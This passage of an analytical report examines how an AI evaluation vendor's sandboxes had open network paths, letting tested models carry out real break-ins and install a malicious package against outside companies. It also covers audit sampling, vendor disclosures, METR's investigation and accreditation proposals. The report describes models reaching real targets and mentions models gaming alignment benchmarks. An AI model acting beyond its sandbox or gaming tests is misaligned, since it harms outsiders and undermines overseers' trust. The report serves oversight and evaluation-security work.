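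ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a vendor, an auditor checks whether it has a sound process for assessing its risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The vendor decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

The SOC 2 criteria call for protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries and for limits on who may move information out. ISO 27001's controls include separating networks and keeping test systems apart from live ones. A careful auditor could apply any of these measures to a sandbox used for hacking tests.

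However, both exist mainly to protect information belonging to a company and its customers. A sandbox full of invented data holds very little worth protecting, so an auditor could reasonably focus on other systems. An open connection from the sandbox puts outsiders at risk, and the company would not describe their systems to its auditor.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a vendor built 1,000 environments in a year and three had an open connection. If an auditor picked 25 at random, the chance of finding a faulty one would be about 7%, even if the auditor tested the outbound paths of all 25.

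A certificate is better evidence about ordinary security, such as how the vendor stores transcripts and access keys, than about isolation. Ordinary security matters too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. A customer shown a certificate should ask for the description of what it covers and check whether that includes the test environments. Irregular's account of its failure mentions neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001.

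### One issue or several

Irregular's public post is the fullest assurance any vendor has given about these failures. Irregular wrote that all the later disclosures concerned the issue Anthropic had made public on 30 July, that this issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", and that nothing remained active. But Anthropic had written that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.

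The two accounts may be consistent if Irregular used "scenario" loosely. Elsewhere in the post, it says that the issues arose in "one of our most sophisticated evaluation sets", and one set could contain all three of the exercises that Anthropic counted separately. In that case the exercises probably shared a fault, and a customer would want to know what else shared it.

Irregular may instead have meant only the exercise with the matching company name. The post says it will focus mainly on that incident and describes no other exercise in detail. The sentence would then be true of the later disclosures Irregular had in mind, but it would leave unexplained the malicious package and the research model's break-ins, both of which Anthropic had reported on 30 July.

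The second reading fits the post better, but Irregular has not confirmed either. On either reading, at least three exercises had an open path, so "a single evaluation scenario" is less reassuring than it sounds.

Irregular's claim that "there are no active issues today" has a similar weakness. Irregular says in the same post that its audit is still under way, so it can only have meant that it knew of no active issues. METR was more careful in its August assurance about its own tests. It called its scan initial, said it currently had no evidence of hacking, and promised a more detailed update, so readers could tell how far METR had got.

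Irregular also gave an assurance about its customers' models, writing that the incident with the matching name revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour and that the models had mainly believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic called Opus 4.7's attack reckless because the model knew that its target was a real company. On this point, Irregular's account was more favourable to the model than Anthropic's own, though Irregular may simply have relied on what Anthropic said in July.

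### What Irregular would not answer

When Martin asked in August whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed attacks. Irregular did not reply when Martin asked whether it was looking specifically for further incidents.

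Irregular already knew more than it was telling, because it had notified Google in late July.

Irregular gives three reasons in its post for saying so little. It deferred to its customers, there is no agreed framework for sharing transcripts, and it considered the incidents themselves already public, so it wrote mainly about its own environments. These are fair reasons for a firm that handles unreleased models under confidentiality terms, but they don't explain why it withheld facts about its own network, such as which setting was wrong and when somebody changed it.

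The post also says that it follows public comments from "all relevant customers". It appears to date from August, several weeks before Google said anything. Irregular may have considered Google's process finished, since Google had decided against an announcement. But a reader in August would have concluded that every affected customer had commented publicly, which was untrue.

Woodward objected that outsiders could not test Irregular's account of its repairs. The same objection applies to the network settings, which the post does not mention. Martin noted that Irregular's spokesperson had denied any "sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic had described the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. The denial is defensible because the model was persistent but used basic techniques.

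Other reactions were milder. According to Globes, experts told CNBC that the coverage had been a little too dramatic, since the models had been told to look for weaknesses. The SC Media columnist called Irregular's repairs, notifications and planned changes "the right response", and saw the larger problem in how customers buy tests, because customers depend on the evaluator's infrastructure and often have no say over it.

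### Four developers and one vendor

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a firm of at most about 50 people. Globes, citing CNBC, lists Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to run advanced hacking tests on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with Irregular.

Sharing a vendor mainly affects how likely developers are to be exposed at the same time, rather than how many are exposed on average. For example, if any vendor has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year, four developers who share one vendor have a 10% chance of all being exposed and a 90% chance that none is. If each has its own vendor, and the vendors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer is exposed rises to about 34%, but the chance that all four are falls to 1 in 10,000. In both cases, the average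 number of developers exposed is 0.4 a year.

When developers share a vendor, a single discovery can protect them all. Anthropic's review in July led to a repair and to warnings for the other three. But each developer may also take comfort from the others. Four well-known customers look like four separate endorsements, but their choice of vendor isn't evidence of isolation if none of them has tested the network.

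A developer's assurance is no more reliable than the vendor's when it only repeats what the vendor said, as OpenAI's did about the repair. A company or public body told by both the developer and the vendor that an environment is sealed should ask how each of them knows, because there is only one source if the developer is relying on the vendor's word.

Irregular also depends on its customers' business, which gives it reason to accept a 48-hour deadline that leaves no time for checks, to keep quiet about a fault that might lose it a contract, and to avoid blaming a customer for a misunderstanding. The public record doesn't show that Irregular hid the open connection for such reasons, and it couldn't have done so while it didn't know the connection was open. But these pressures grow once a vendor knows about a fault, so a customer has most reason to ask for independent evidence just after a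 failure.

Using a second vendor for the hacking tests would reduce dependence on the first, but few firms could do the work. Finding another firm to check the network would be easier, because thousands of security firms have the ordinary network skills required.

### What a developer could learn by looking

A developer that inspects the environment could unintentionally train its next model on the exercises its staff see there. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, describes a related doubt about alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as intended. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks.

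The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep solutions from the developer, but a weak reason to hide the firewall rules, because the developer usually sees far more of the test through its own interface than those rules would reveal. A vendor worried about leaks should first ask the developer not to store or train on the exchanges that pass through that interface. Of the details needed for an isolation check, only the credentials are awkward to share, because a password planted as a clue may reveal a step of the solution. The vendor can enter the credentials itself while the customer watches the outside server.

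A developer could also use inspection to sway the result. It might overlook a doubtful setting while its model performs poorly, then declare the environment faulty when the model shows an alarming ability that puts the release at risk. The developer and vendor can prevent most of this by inspecting the environment before any scores exist. If someone finds a fault later, the vendor should report the original scores alongside those from the repeated tests.

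Influence over publication is a more immediate concern. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. It adds that experts worry about the reviewers' independence because the two companies choose them.

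### METR's investigation

An independent inspector who reports only on the network would avoid both problems. In the Anthropic incidents, METR comes closest to that role. By 9 September it had signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also planned to let METR run the models concerned.

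METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by late November. Eight weeks from 9 September ended on 4 November, but Anthropic had said METR could take as long as it needed. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, though the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this work is separate from the investigation.

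METR's access has since grown. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Six people have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and CNA reports that they can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. NDTV adds that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, and that the team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

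These terms are much better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, when the company could have vetoed the whole review. They don't apply to every evaluator, because Anthropic plans three tiers of access and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. An isolation inspector would need at least the middle tier's rights, which include publishing without approval.

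According to METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. An isolation report should need far less redaction, since the number of machines that failed to reach an outside server is unlikely to be a trade secret.

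METR's investigation may not explain the network fault. Anthropic has described giving METR access to Anthropic's own transcripts and employees, but not to Irregular's settings or traffic logs. METR can use the transcripts to work out which machines a model used to reach the internet and why the model continued. It would need Irregular's records to find out which setting was wrong, who changed it, and which other exercises had the same fault.

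Six people is also a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a penetration-testing company, welcomes the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had asked for. Krell's objection is strong for an inspector judging a whole company, but much weaker for one checking whether a few hundred machines can reach the internet.

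An isolation inspector could borrow a rule from Apollo Research's terms for its work inside OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Under the same rule, an inspector's report would separate what the inspector measured from what the vendor's engineers said. thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

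### Standards, accreditation and law

The white paper Irregular promised in August does not seem to have appeared by late November. It could be valuable, because Irregular has seen more of these tests than almost anyone. But a standard that a vendor writes after its own failure needs independent review, and customers can't rely on a promised document in the meantime.

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are for organisations that evaluate highly capable agents as well as those that train them, so they cover a firm like Irregular. The agencies recommend that independent outside auditors assess an organisation's protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection, according to The Vanguard USA. The practices are voluntary, however, and a vendor can claim to follow them without anyone checking. The Australian government has also issued guidance, *Securing AI testing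 environments*.

Accreditation would add the check. Cotra warns against rushing into it, arguing that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape human control, she says, and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could prove false. She is writing about loss of control in general, and her objection applies much less to isolation. "No machine in this environment can reach an unlisted address" is a standard claim that one successful connection would disprove, so isolation is a sensible place for accreditation to start.

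ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, would be a closer model than ISO 27001. It covers whether a laboratory's particular tests are valid and calls for comparing results with those of other laboratories. An accrediting body could give each vendor an environment with ten hidden open paths and require the vendor's own check to find them all. A check that misses one path in five would pass only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The body could repeat the exercise with new paths every few months. This would test the vendor's skill at finding faults, but a customer would still need the result of the check on its own environment.

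The market is small, and if only two or three vendors qualify for accreditation, developers become more dependent on each of them. A mistake in the accrediting body's test would also affect every accredited vendor. New firms would find it easier to enter the market if the requirements covered only the network and left vendors free to design their own hacking exercises.

Laws and public pledges have so far focused on developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no qualifications for those third parties. Neither the accord nor the law would have required anyone to test Irregular's network.

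A law on AI auditors could borrow from the independence test Anthropic now sets for its evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Irregular works for several developers, so whether it passes would depend on how much of its income comes from each, and it has not published those figures. The law would also have to require someone to inspect the evaluators' own environments. Otherwise, requiring developers to commission more outside tests would send more models to the same few vendors, whose networks nobody else has checked.
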